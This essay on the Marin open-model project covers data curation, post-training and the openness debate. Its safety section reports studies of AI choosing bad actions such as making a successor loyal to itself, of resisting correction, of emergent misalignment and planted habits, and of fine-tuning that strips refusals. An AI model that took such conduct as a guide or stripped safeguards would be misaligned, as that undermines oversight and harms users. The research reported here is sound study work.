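These checks seem to have worked. Hall described the run in September as "almost boringly well" behaved, and when hardware failed, the software restarted the run automatically.

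### Twenty-five trillion tokens from other people

*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes where the text came from. The team started with 152 open datasets containing 18.7 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Most of the tokens come from a few large collections by Ai2, Nvidia, Hugging Face and a European Union project called High-Performance Language Technologies. The smaller sources include library books, mathematics problems and records of AI agents working on programming tasks.

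Many of these datasets come from the same web crawls, and removing duplicates across all of them cut 2.13 trillion tokens. The team then deleted every document that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark's answers, which removed another 13.7 billion tokens. Checking the whole collection should make leaks like the one in Marin 32B's first cooldown less likely, but it can't catch reworded questions.

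To decide how often to use each kind of text, the team sorted the documents into 200 groups, based on 40 topics and five levels of quality. It then trained more than 1,000 small models on different mixtures and fitted a formula that predicts benchmark scores from the share of each group. This is more systematic than choosing the mixtures by hand, as was done for Marin 8B. But it steers the data towards whatever the benchmarks measure, perhaps at the expense of other kinds of text, as happened with RedPajama's filters.

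Marin publishes the list of sources and the processing code but does not host copies of the data, so anyone who wants the text has to download it from the original owners. Held's reason is that creators should stay in control of their work, so that anything they withdraw also disappears from Marin's future downloads. He accepts that this makes exact reproduction impossible. One of the sources, a large collection of program code from Hugging Face, shrinks a little whenever programmers ask for their files to be removed.

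After the Books3 lawsuits, this arrangement may also be legally safer for Marin, though Held doesn't give that as a reason. It meets the requirements for LF AI & Data's top class of openness, but an auditor a few years later may find that part of the training data is gone.

### A forecast that the team meant to beat

Before pretraining was far along, the team published a forecast of the finished model's score on Paloma, the test texts it had also used for Marin 8B. It based the forecast on runs 300 times smaller, which would be around 8 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The forecast and the record of the run are on a public GitHub page. In early September, about two weeks in, Hall wrote that the run was consistent with the predictions.

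Open Athena called the forecast a lower bound on performance because the team planned to keep improving the model during training. A worse result would still count against the team, but a better one would show little about the accuracy of its scaling law. The 129B forecast was a stricter test because a miss in either direction counted as an error.

Dial records five changes during the run. The team replaced the software that sends tokens to the experts, changed the data mix twice, and lengthened the training texts twice, from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. It kept the number of tokens per step constant, so the number of texts in each batch fell from about 11,000 to about 700.

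The new software should mainly have affected speed, and may help explain the early finish. The data changes matter more for the forecast. Paloma's texts stay the same, so its scores can be compared across the run, unlike the training loss. But if the final score beats the forecast, the better data could be the reason. The fairest test of the scaling law would compare the model with its forecast just before the first data change. Outsiders can try this because the team published its measurements throughout the run.

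The result is a base model. Dial writes that it is meant partly to give Marin and others something to post-train, and that he kept the design fairly conventional so that existing reinforcement learning research would apply. The team had already practised post-training on Snowball.

### Snowball and its hundred variants

Snowball was the first Marin model to get serious post-training. Feuer announced version 0.1 on 29 October 2026. The team made more than 100 post-trained variants from the base model and published a map of how they are related, with the data, code and reasoning behind each.

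The team made version 0.1 from 14 of these models, using four methods. It trained some models on example conversations and others by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The third method changes the model's preference between possible next tokens at particular points in a text, and the fourth merges the weights of several models into one. Most variants got worse on at least some benchmarks, even when they improved overall.

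Such a map would help someone who finds that the released model has a bad habit, such as inventing test results when a program fails to run. She could test the model's ancestors, find the first one with the habit and look at the data its developers used in that step. If the habit came from a merge, she could check which parent had it. Open weights alone would give her only the final model to test.

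The team compared Snowball with other models of similar size by ranking them all on each benchmark and averaging the ranks. Snowball's mean rank was 8.13, and that of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was 8.93. Lower is better, but the difference of 0.80 is well within the margin of error. For k models and N benchmarks, the smallest gap that counts as significant is

q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

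where q is a constant that depends on k and the chosen level of confidence. Here the gap would have to be 4.14. Because it shrinks with the square root of N, the team would need about 27 times as many benchmarks to establish a difference of 0.80.

The comparison therefore can't show whether one model is better or the two are equally good. It may also slightly overstate Snowball's performance, because the team used the same evaluation policy to decide which variants to build on, and the best score among many variants is usually partly due to luck.

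From this comparison, the team estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of its size. GPT-OSS came out in August 2025, almost fifteen months before Snowball 0.1, which fits the upper end. The lag may have shrunk since Marin 8B, even though Marin 8B matched a Llama model that was only ten months old. That model, Llama 3.1 8B, was no longer the best open-weight model of its size by then, and Marin 8B matched it as a base model, which is easier than keeping pace in post-training.

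The team also compared the models after adjusting for the computation each one took. Snowball came first with a mean rank of 5.18, ahead of the smaller GPT-OSS model at 8.29, though its lead over the second-best model was not significant. Feuer calls the science behind such comparisons immature. Many developers also do not disclose how much computation they used, so their figures are estimates.

### Why post-training data is harder to open

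Part of the lag comes from a shortage of public data. Base model developers could start with text that people had put on the web for other reasons. Hall (2026) argues in *There is no posttraining data commons* that post-training has no comparable source, because reinforcement learning needs tasks instead of documents.

Suppose a travel agent rebooks a passenger after a storm. By the next day, the free seats and fares have changed, the passenger has gone home, and nobody can repeat the job. To turn it into training data, someone has to build a copy of the booking system that always starts in the same state (Hall calls this copy the "world"), write down what the passenger wanted, give the model tools for searching and booking, and write a grader that scores the result. A transcript of the original phone call would supply only a small part of this.

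Software is the main exception, since programmers already save old versions of their code, describe faults in writing and write tests. Even there, most of the material is unusable. Hall gives the example of SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming tasks, whose developers collected about 90,000 proposed changes from 12 Python projects. Only 11,407 had been accepted, were linked to a description of the problem and came with a test. About 80% of those could not be made to run, which left 2,294.

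OpenAI later paid 93 programmers to review 1,699 of these tasks. They flagged more than two thirds for problems such as vague instructions or unfair tests, and OpenAI kept 500. A later audit found that about a sixth of the 500 were broken too. If the unreviewed tasks were no better, the original 90,000 changes would yield roughly 560 sound tasks, or one in 160.

Training can tolerate more errors than a test like SWE-bench can, but a bad grader still harms reinforcement learning because it rewards the model for whatever satisfies the grader. Hall compares making tasks to manufacturing, since it often means reconstructing information that nobody recorded, whereas filtering web text means discarding what is bad.

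This makes post-training data expensive, and companies that have paid for it have little reason to give it away. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) warns that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly moving out of reach for most groups, as pretraining had by early 2023. He thinks enough money and commitment could solve the problem. He also lists open environments for reinforcement learning among the questions researchers have neglected.

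### Help from outside

Feuer writes that Snowball was the first Marin model with substantial contributions from researchers outside Open Athena and Stanford. Harshit Varma of the University of California, Berkeley used a training method called Plateau Dropping to make Snowball better at using the command line. Donghyun Lee, also at Berkeley, worked on the reinforcement learning software and trained a version of Snowball that specialises in programming. Marianna Nezhurina of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany trained the model to correct its own mistakes.

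Marin had invited outsiders to take part since its launch in May 2025, but by Feuer's account they contributed little beyond advice for more than a year. Post-training may suit outsiders better than pretraining does. They can't test an idea on a run that occupies 768 GPUs, but they can train a finished base model further on a modest budget and return a better version. Open weights alone would allow this, but Marin's map and code also show outsiders what the team has already tried and let the team build on their results.

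The larger but less visible outside contribution came from Ai2, Nvidia and the other dataset developers, who did most of the work of collecting and cleaning the text for the 535B model. Marin would have serious difficulty if several of them stopped publishing their datasets.

### Who still trains fully open models

Ai2 has been the most important of these developers, but in 2026 its future looked doubtful. GeekWire reported that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and its chief operating officer were leaving, and that it had also lost key researchers to Microsoft. Nathan Lambert, who started Ai2's Tülu 3 post-training project according to Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, also left and now runs Trillium Labs, a nonprofit for post-training research.

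Ai2 still trains models from scratch, however. On 30 November 2026 it released five base models, with training data, code and 1,707 checkpoints. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* gives their sizes as 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest took about 8.5 × 10²² FLOPs by the usual rule, about a thirtieth of the compute used for Marin's 535B. Ai2 made the models small so that researchers can study them on modest hardware. In its announcement of the week's releases, Ai2 said that its commitment to accessible research was unchanged.

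Ai2 may also return to larger models. In Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), Iz Beltagy, research lead of the Olmo team, names "scaled pretraining" among the team's plans. Ai2 has a new computing cluster for this work, part of a five-year, $152 million project. Nvidia is contributing $77 million, and the US National Science Foundation is contributing the rest. Neither the plan nor the funding commits Ai2 to another model as large as Olmo 3 32B.

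Nvidia's Nemotron models are almost fully open. Nvidia has far more money and chips than Marin or Ai2, and Marin relies heavily on Nvidia's datasets. K2-Horizon, from a university in Abu Dhabi, is one of the few recent sizable fully open projects outside the United States.

Nvidia or its chief executive's foundation supports all three American efforts, so a change of strategy at one company could weaken most of the field at once. Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, writes that it isn't clear who will pay for the next generations of open models in general.

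In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue that governments should fund open models. They note that private companies pretrained all of the strongest and most widely used open models, and that these companies can stop releasing them at any time. As of May 2025, Llama 3.1 8B had about six million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, and OLMo 2 7B had 29,000. Tan and colleagues want public money for running and post-training models as well as for pretraining, and want public institutions to have a say in how people use them.

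The 535B model supports the part of their argument about running models. Its weights alone take up about 1.1 terabytes at 16-bit precision, too much for a standard server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. Many university researchers will be able to download the model and read everything about its training but not run it. Snowball's weights take up about 134 gigabytes, which would fit on such a server.

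A private gift paid for Marin's run, the largest fully open one so far, which is evidence against the stronger claim that openness depends on governments. Tan and colleagues would reply that one gift does not make a stable system, and the grant, which lasts about a year, supports their point. Critics expect public projects to be slow, to struggle to attract talent and to serve whoever controls the budget. Tan and colleagues accept this concern as valid but cite public science that worked, such as the physics laboratory CERN. Those examples show that public institutions can do this kind of work well, though CERN never had to keep up with private competitors that replace their products every few months.

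A better argument for public funding is that open projects share much more of the work they pay for. Ai2 estimates that exploratory work can take up to 82% of the effort of training a model. If that work stays private, every other laboratory has to pay to repeat it, and releasing the finished weights does little to help.

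## Safety studies that needed training data and checkpoints

Few safety researchers can afford to pretrain a model, so they depend heavily on what others release. They can answer some questions with only the finished weights. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, a 2025 study carried out partly at Stanford, tested 14 models on 200 books and didn't need the training data because the researchers already knew which texts to look for. Other questions also require the training data or checkpoints saved during training.

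### Models that never read the hazardous text

Developers usually deal with dangerous knowledge after pretraining, by training the model to refuse certain requests. Once the weights are public, anyone can undo this with further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tried to keep the knowledge out of the models by removing text on hazardous biology from the training data before pretraining. The team was mostly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute.

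The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for listed terms, such as "pathogen", and passed the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain hazardous material. A newspaper report about a hospital infection might fail the first check but pass the second. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

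The team compared models that differed only in their data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, mostly web text from DCLM. One model trained on unfiltered data. For another, the team removed every document flagged by the word list alone, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in the final phase. For a third, the team kept flagged documents in the final phase if the classifier identified them as harmless, so it removed only 5.0% of that phase's documents. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text twice to make up the difference.

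The team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. Each question has four options, but always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, so the team dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

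The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. On the first, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but a post-training method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, lowered the score further. Filtering caused no apparent overall loss of general knowledge or everyday reasoning. There was not much hazardous knowledge to remove, though. The team trained the unfiltered model only until it scored about 50% on the original test, four points higher than always picking the longest answer.

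Filtering stood out for how long it lasted. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood. Even further training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, but they expect good training text on truly dangerous subjects to be expensive to obtain.

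Filtering did not stop a model from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt or found with a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of safeguards withstood supplied text and further training together. Teaching the models false biology did not help and sometimes raised their scores on the hazardous questions.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered toxic and other harmful text from training data, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn a precise scientific fact only from the few documents that contain it, but needs no special knowledge to be rude or compliant.

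The team released its models and filtering code but withheld the removed text as a precaution. Outsiders can therefore study how the filter affects a model more easily than they can check individual filtering decisions.

### How text about AI affects a model's choices

The web contains a lot of fiction and research about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether training on such text makes a model more likely to choose similar actions itself. Half of the team was from the AI safety group Geodesic Research.

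The study used the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* as its baseline and pretrained three more. Each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, so reusing the first model saved considerable money. For one new model, the team removed most discussion of AI from the training data. For the other two, it kept the ordinary text and added machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

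The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The team based some questions on articles about AI safety and others on textbooks. It generated thousands of documents about situations like those in each article question, but none for the textbook questions. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action:

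| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The textbook column is the fairer test because the added documents did not cover those situations. The fall from 40% to 6% suggests that the model learned something more general than answers to particular questions.

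The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Random guessing would pick the bad action half the time, so 45% is already close to guessing, and the documents about bad behaviour only moved the model to the guessing rate. They had no effect on the textbook questions. After post-training, that model behaved better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has read more about bad behaviour may be easier to train out of behaving badly. The filtered model provides better evidence because it chose the bad action less often on both sets of questions, though the team trained only one model of each kind and can't say how much the results would vary by chance.

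The benefit of good examples persisted after post-training. The team trained all four models on the same conversation and preference data, which Ai2 had published for Olmo 3. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the baseline chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI.

Adding the good documents only at the very end of pretraining worked almost as well as including them throughout. After post-training, the model that got them late chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the other. A researcher with only the weights of a finished base model could try the late addition if she could find suitable ordinary text to mix in, but she could not test how the web text used in the original training had affected the model.

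The good examples lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four percentage points, and one science test score fell from 85% to 74% when the documents appeared throughout training. They also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly unsafe examples makes a model behave badly in general. Because the model only chose between two written actions, the result shows what it predicts an AI assistant would choose, which may not match what a more capable model would do with real tools.

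### Proving where a model came from

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that a company that suspects someone else's chatbot is a modified copy of its model can get better evidence from the order of the training data than from comparing the two models' answers. Comparing answers is unreliable because models trained separately on similar text can resemble each other more than a model resembles its own modified copy. All six researchers, including Liang, are at Stanford.

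The method relies on models retaining recent training text slightly better than older text. If the suspect model is a copy, it should give slightly higher probabilities to passages that appeared late in the original's training. A model trained independently should not show this pattern, because the original's developer shuffled the passages.

Some passages are easy to predict for any model, such as the standard wording of a software licence. To allow for this, the researchers also measure each passage's probability under a reference model that is known to be independent. The score for passage x is

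s = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p is the suspect model's probability and p₀ the reference model's. They then rank the passages by score, rank them again by their place in the training order, and calculate how well the two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of passages and d is the difference between a passage's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

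In a small example, the original model reads five passages, numbered 1 to 5 in that order. Their ranks by score, from lowest to highest, are 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4, which differ from the passage numbers by 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The squares of these differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Because 8 of the 120 possible orderings match the reading order at least this well, a correlation of 0.8 from only five passages is weak evidence.

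Real correlations are much weaker, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the researchers compensate by using more passages. When two rankings of a million passages are unrelated, ρ typically differs from zero by about 0.001. A correlation of 0.01 is ten times that chance variation, which is overwhelming evidence that the rankings are related.

The researchers ran the test on more than 40 modified versions of Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million. Three of the weakest results came from small models whose further training had badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text. Such training could hide a model's origin, but it would also make the model worse.

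The test, which needs the training order as well as the model's weights, also exposed a mistake in an open release. EleutherAI had said that one version of its 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained on a dataset with duplicates removed. The test strongly suggests that the model was trained on the version with duplicates, because the probability of a chance match with that version's training order is about 10⁻⁶⁰. Researchers often use this model to study how training works, so some have probably linked its behaviour to the wrong dataset.

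It is harder to identify a model from text it has written, such as posts by a suspected bot. One version of the test looks for phrases that match the training data, and needs several hundred thousand tokens. A more sensitive version repeats the last part of training with the data in a different order, then checks whether the text is unusually probable under the original model. Ai2 had already released three OLMo 2 checkpoints trained on different shuffles of the same 50 billion tokens, so the researchers could try this second version without retraining a large model. With 640 tokens of text and 7B models, the median probability of a chance match was about 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave a probability above 0.06.

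The guarantee against false accusations depends on a properly random shuffle. Levanter's original shuffling formula would not strictly qualify, because it kept consecutive documents a fixed distance apart. The test also requires the exact order of the data, which can be difficult to recover even for an open model. Kuditipudi and colleagues thank two people for helping them reconstruct OLMo's data order.

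A developer that keeps its training records secret can still use them to run the test privately, but an accused company or a court would have to take the result on trust. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose that developers who won't publish all their training data could disclose the order of part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles. Outsiders could then verify a claim without seeing the rest.

### Test questions in other words

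Contamination matters for safety because people use test scores to decide whether a model is ready for release or needs regulation. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) gives GPT-4 as an example. OpenAI had said there was no contamination, but the model solved all ten sampled programming problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

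The Stanford review that Liang described to Air Street Press covered 30 models, nine of which came with enough information about overlap between training and test data. Four of the nine (Pythia, OLMo, StarCoder 2 and RedPajama-INCITE) had public training data that anyone could search. For the other five, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, the developers had published their own analysis or described how they removed test questions, and outsiders had to trust these accounts. The review's standard was lenient, since it did not assess the quality of the developers' methods.

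Most of those methods look for matching strings of text, so they miss reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such questions in all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining text, about 260 gigabytes in total.

They first used an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, to find the training examples most similar to each test question. They then asked a language model whether solving each example would be enough to solve the question. They checked the language model's judgments against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It missed a fair number of true matches but rarely reported a false one.

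The researchers found at least one match for 76% of the problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Standard filters removed hardly any of the matches. A rule that looks for 13 matching words in a row, similar to the one Marin used for the 535B model, caught about 6% of the Codeforces matches and 0.1% of the MBPP matches.

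The 100% figure for MBPP is less worrying than it sounds. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, which programmers do all the time, so any large collection of code will contain solutions. A model that has learned from them has learned something useful.

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, both on that half and on the half left out of training. Scores on a second detective-story test didn't improve, which suggests that the model had learned the style of MuSR rather than how to reason. But the second test was a poor check, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it even before this training.

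The other tests gave mixed results. Reworded puzzles barely helped on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and sometimes lowered the score. Reworded MBPP exercises raised the score on MBPP and also raised the score on a different programming test from 55% to 67%, so at least some of the improvement carried over.

In a more realistic experiment, the researchers included each reworded question at the rate they had estimated for such matches in MBPP, about four in every 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 scored 11 points higher on unseen MuSR questions than a model trained without the reworded ones. More than half of that gap arose because the comparison model got worse during training. Two Qwen models showed gains of 10 and 11 points without this problem. The experiment shows that a realistic amount of contamination can inflate a score. However, the search found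 no reworded MuSR questions in Olmo 3's data, so the experiment does not show that contamination inflated the model's published MuSR score.

Open weights were enough for the Qwen experiments, which compared two versions of the same model, but were no use for the search itself. The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, an error the Olmo team has since fixed. This error and the GSM8K questions in Marin 32B's training data were both accidents in projects that were trying to avoid contamination.

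Spiesberger and colleagues worry that because Olmo is unusually easy to check for contamination, readers will wrongly conclude that it is unusually contaminated. They point out that this would give developers a reason to keep their data secret.

### Tracing a fault to its examples

Ai2 (2026), describing work by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a fault in the preference data used in Olmo 3's post-training. Each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred one. Training on this data improved Olmo 3 overall but also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions presented as fiction.

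Goodfire compared the model with the checkpoint from before preference training and traced part of the change to examples in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one discouraged compliance. It then tested targeted changes to the data. The method also showed that the model had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, which no safety test would have looked for. Ai2, which has an obvious interest in promoting this account, gives no figures for how much of the fault Goodfire explained or repaired. Still, Goodfire could not have found the examples behind the harmful compliance with only the final weights, although it could have measured the compliance.

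Intermediate checkpoints also help researchers test tools for finding hidden faults. Researchers often plant a known habit in a model and see whether a tool can detect it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used two methods to plant habits, such as bringing up Italian food, in a small OLMo 2 model. In the first, the researchers altered about 1% of the examples in Ai2's original preference data and repeated that stage of training. In the second, they added the habit to the finished model. The paper mainly concludes that the training method strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret the resulting model. The second method needs only weights, but a tool tested only that way may perform differently on habits a model picked up during normal training.

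### Whose models the researchers used

| Study | Open materials used | What open weights alone would have allowed |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | DCLM text, the Pythia design | Tests of post-training safeguards, but not of filtering |
| Tice and colleagues | The *Deep Ignorance* baseline, DCLM, Olmo 3's post-training data | Adding documents to a finished base model |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Data order of Pythia and OLMo, OLMo 2 checkpoints | Less reliable comparisons of answers |
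| Spiesberger and colleagues | Olmo 3's training data | Training on reworded questions, but not finding them |
| Goodfire, according to Ai2 | Olmo 3's preference data, checkpoints and tests | Measuring the fault, but not tracing it |

Ai2 and EleutherAI supplied most of the training data and checkpoints for these studies. Few safety studies seem to have used Marin's models or Levanter, and even Stanford's provenance test used Pythia and OLMo. Both model families are older than Marin's, and Ai2 publishes checkpoints and data for each stage of post-training, which Marin did not do seriously until Snowball.

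*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* measured the probability that each of 255 small models from the Marin project gave to answers expressing a risky attitude, such as a wish to gain influence or to resist correction. Larger models were more likely to agree with statements about improving themselves, copying themselves and influencing people. Agreement with statements about scheming or resisting correction stayed flat or fell, by at most 0.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computation.

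The pattern was similar across three training datasets, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. But a model may agree with a statement without acting on it, so the study is better evidence of how web text portrays AI than of how a powerful model would behave.

Marin may be more useful to safety researchers as a guide to training models. O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* project, advises colleagues to pay special attention to developers' reports on how they trained their models, and names Marin's among the most interesting. A group that has to pretrain its own models can learn from Marin's mistakes without using its weights.

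### The objection from scale

The models in these experiments are small and weak by current standards, and may not show the behaviours that worry safety researchers most. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their 6.9B models, which can't use tools or work through long tasks and so couldn't be tested for sabotage or for pretending to be well behaved during training.

Even when a behaviour appears in smaller open models, it may be much milder. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites earlier results in which narrowly unsafe training made misaligned answers about 300 times as common in OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only ten times as common in Qwen 2.5. A remedy that works on the weaker effect might fail on the stronger one. Filtering might also fail at larger scale, because a more capable model could work out some of the missing biology from the remaining science.

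The objection is less damaging to the other studies. Searching for leaked test questions requires only the training data, not a powerful model. The provenance test was least reliable on the smallest models, so larger ones may well be easier to identify.

Researchers can also measure how a result changes with model size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) trained Pythia models as classifiers and estimated how much compute it takes to make them resist misleading inputs to a fixed standard. The compute grew with model size to the power of 0.60, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. This is encouraging because pretraining compute grows faster, but the result covers one narrow kind of safety, and plausible exponents range widely, from 0.42 to 0.78.

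A more direct answer is to run the experiments on larger open models. O'Brien and his colleagues have since trained Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on machine-written documents about how AI systems can be misaligned. They report that they could control which forms of misalignment spread to the model's wider behaviour. The model has about 17 times as many parameters as the models in *Alignment Pretraining*, and the team did not have to pretrain it.

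Researchers could extend such work using Marin's 535B model. By the usual rule, the last 1% of its training took about 2.5 × 10²² FLOPs, roughly as much as pretraining a 6.9B model on 550 billion tokens. A group with suitable hardware could therefore start from a late checkpoint, change the data and compare the result with Marin's own model, using about as much compute as one *Deep Ignorance* run.

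A late change in training can't answer every question. It can't show what happens when a model is never trained on hazardous text, because the model has already been trained on it. Repeating the whole 535B run with a filter would cost about 110 times as much as one of the small runs. Deception and sabotage may also depend on reinforcement learning, which the base model has not had. The model is very new, so for now the larger open runs address the objection mainly by making better experiments possible.

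## Whether published recipes spread capability

The code, data and checkpoints that would let a safety group rerun the end of Marin's 535B training can also help a company or government build a strong model. Critics of open release have mostly written about weights, but much of their reasoning also applies to recipes, meaning the data sources, code, settings and records of what failed that another team would need to train a similar model.

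### The case against publishing recipes

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), who work at a Brussels think tank, argue in *Beyond the Binary* that developers should release the weights of an advanced model only after showing that they can manage its risks. Nobody can recall weights once people have copied them, and users can cheaply train away a model's refusals, sometimes without meaning to. Özcan and her co-authors also reject the argument that open models must be safe because no catastrophe has happened yet. A developer might discover that a model is dangerous only after publishing it.

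A developer can't recall a published recipe either. Released weights improve only if someone trains them further, but a team with more chips or better data can use a recipe to build a stronger model than the original.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) treat the release of each part of a model as a separate decision. They want standards for which components developers should release, based on the risks of different combinations. For example, training code alone is little use without a large cluster, and weights alone don't show how to build the next model. LF AI & Data's top class of openness doesn't allow such choices.

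Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wanted AI companies to guard their training methods as well as their weights, because learning those methods could help a rival as much as a cluster ten times larger. Marin's published gains are smaller but still substantial. If its 3.6-fold practical speedup carried over to other hardware, a team still using a recipe like Delphi's could, by switching, train an equally good model with little more than a quarter of the chip time.

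Marin released the code and weights of its 8B and 32B models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets closed developers use them commercially without sharing what they build.

Someone who trains a model from a published recipe can also leave out safety measures that would be hard to undo with only the weights. The data filter in *Deep Ignorance* was one such measure, but anyone with the recipe and enough chips can train the same model without it.

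### Openness as a safety measure

Liang denies that there is a trade-off between openness and safety. He told Air Street Press in late 2024 that openness is "essential for safety" because it lets researchers study models, lets outsiders audit them, and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. He added that testers routinely got past the safeguards of closed models within hours, so keeping a model closed offers less protection than it seems.

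The studies of contamination, filtering and training order support the first part of this argument. Liang's comparison of auditing models to auditing open source software such as Linux is weaker. A programmer who finds a security hole in Linux can write a patch that users can install without losing anything, but researchers who find a fault in a model's training data may have to retrain the model, and the faulty copies remain in circulation.

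His point about safeguards also proves less than he suggests. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, accepts that safeguards fail but compares them to keeping a pistol in a locked cabinet instead of on the table. A lock that a determined thief can break still stops other people. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) favours open release but concedes that access limits and filters at OpenAI and Anthropic measurably reduce several kinds of risk.

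Liang and his critics largely agree on how openness affects the concentration of power. A company that uses open weights still depends on another developer to release the next version, while a published recipe helps it build its own. Liang sees this as a benefit, but people who worry more about how many groups can build dangerous models see it as a drawback.

Liang conceded that anyone who believes the most catastrophic predictions "just shouldn't build models at all." His case for openness therefore depends on those predictions being wrong, or at least too pessimistic. But he does not address a position between building openly and not building. Someone might think that every additional capable developer increases the danger, see no way to stop the existing ones, and want to avoid adding more. That person would consider a published recipe worse than a few closed laboratories. Özcan and colleagues'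 tiered releases are another intermediate position, in which developers can build a model and withhold parts of it.

Landay made a newer case for full openness in August 2026, in the article from Stanford HAI. He worries that a few firms decide who gets access and on what terms, and that outsiders can't detect faults in those firms' models. He points to an order from the US Commerce Department that forced Anthropic to take two models offline, cutting off the people who relied on them. He doesn't claim that closed models are always less safe in the short term.

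That example supports open weights, since a customer with a downloaded copy could have kept working without seeing the training data. Landay's better argument for full openness is historical. He notes that the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, and mixture-of-experts routing both came from published research, which other laboratories could examine and build on. But OpenAI and other closed developers also built on the transformer, so the same history is strong evidence that published methods spread capability.

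Andy Konwinski, who co-founded Databricks, takes the threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he argues that a technology becomes safer when many capable people can look for its mistakes, as happened in medicine and aviation. He wants a well-funded research commons with its own large computers, but rejects "openness at all costs". Such an institution could in principle let approved researchers study unpublished training data and checkpoints, though Konwinski doesn't propose this. This would preserve much of the benefit for safety research, but somebody would have to decide whom to approve, and it would reduce the open participation that Marin relies on.

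Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, sees self-interest throughout the debate. Cheap open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Academics, including Artzi, need open models for their research. Nvidia benefits if many organisations train models and none grows large enough to design its own chips. If he is right about Nvidia, the company profits from the spread of capability that critics of published recipes fear. Its chief executive's foundation paid for Marin's largest run.

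### When stronger weights are already free

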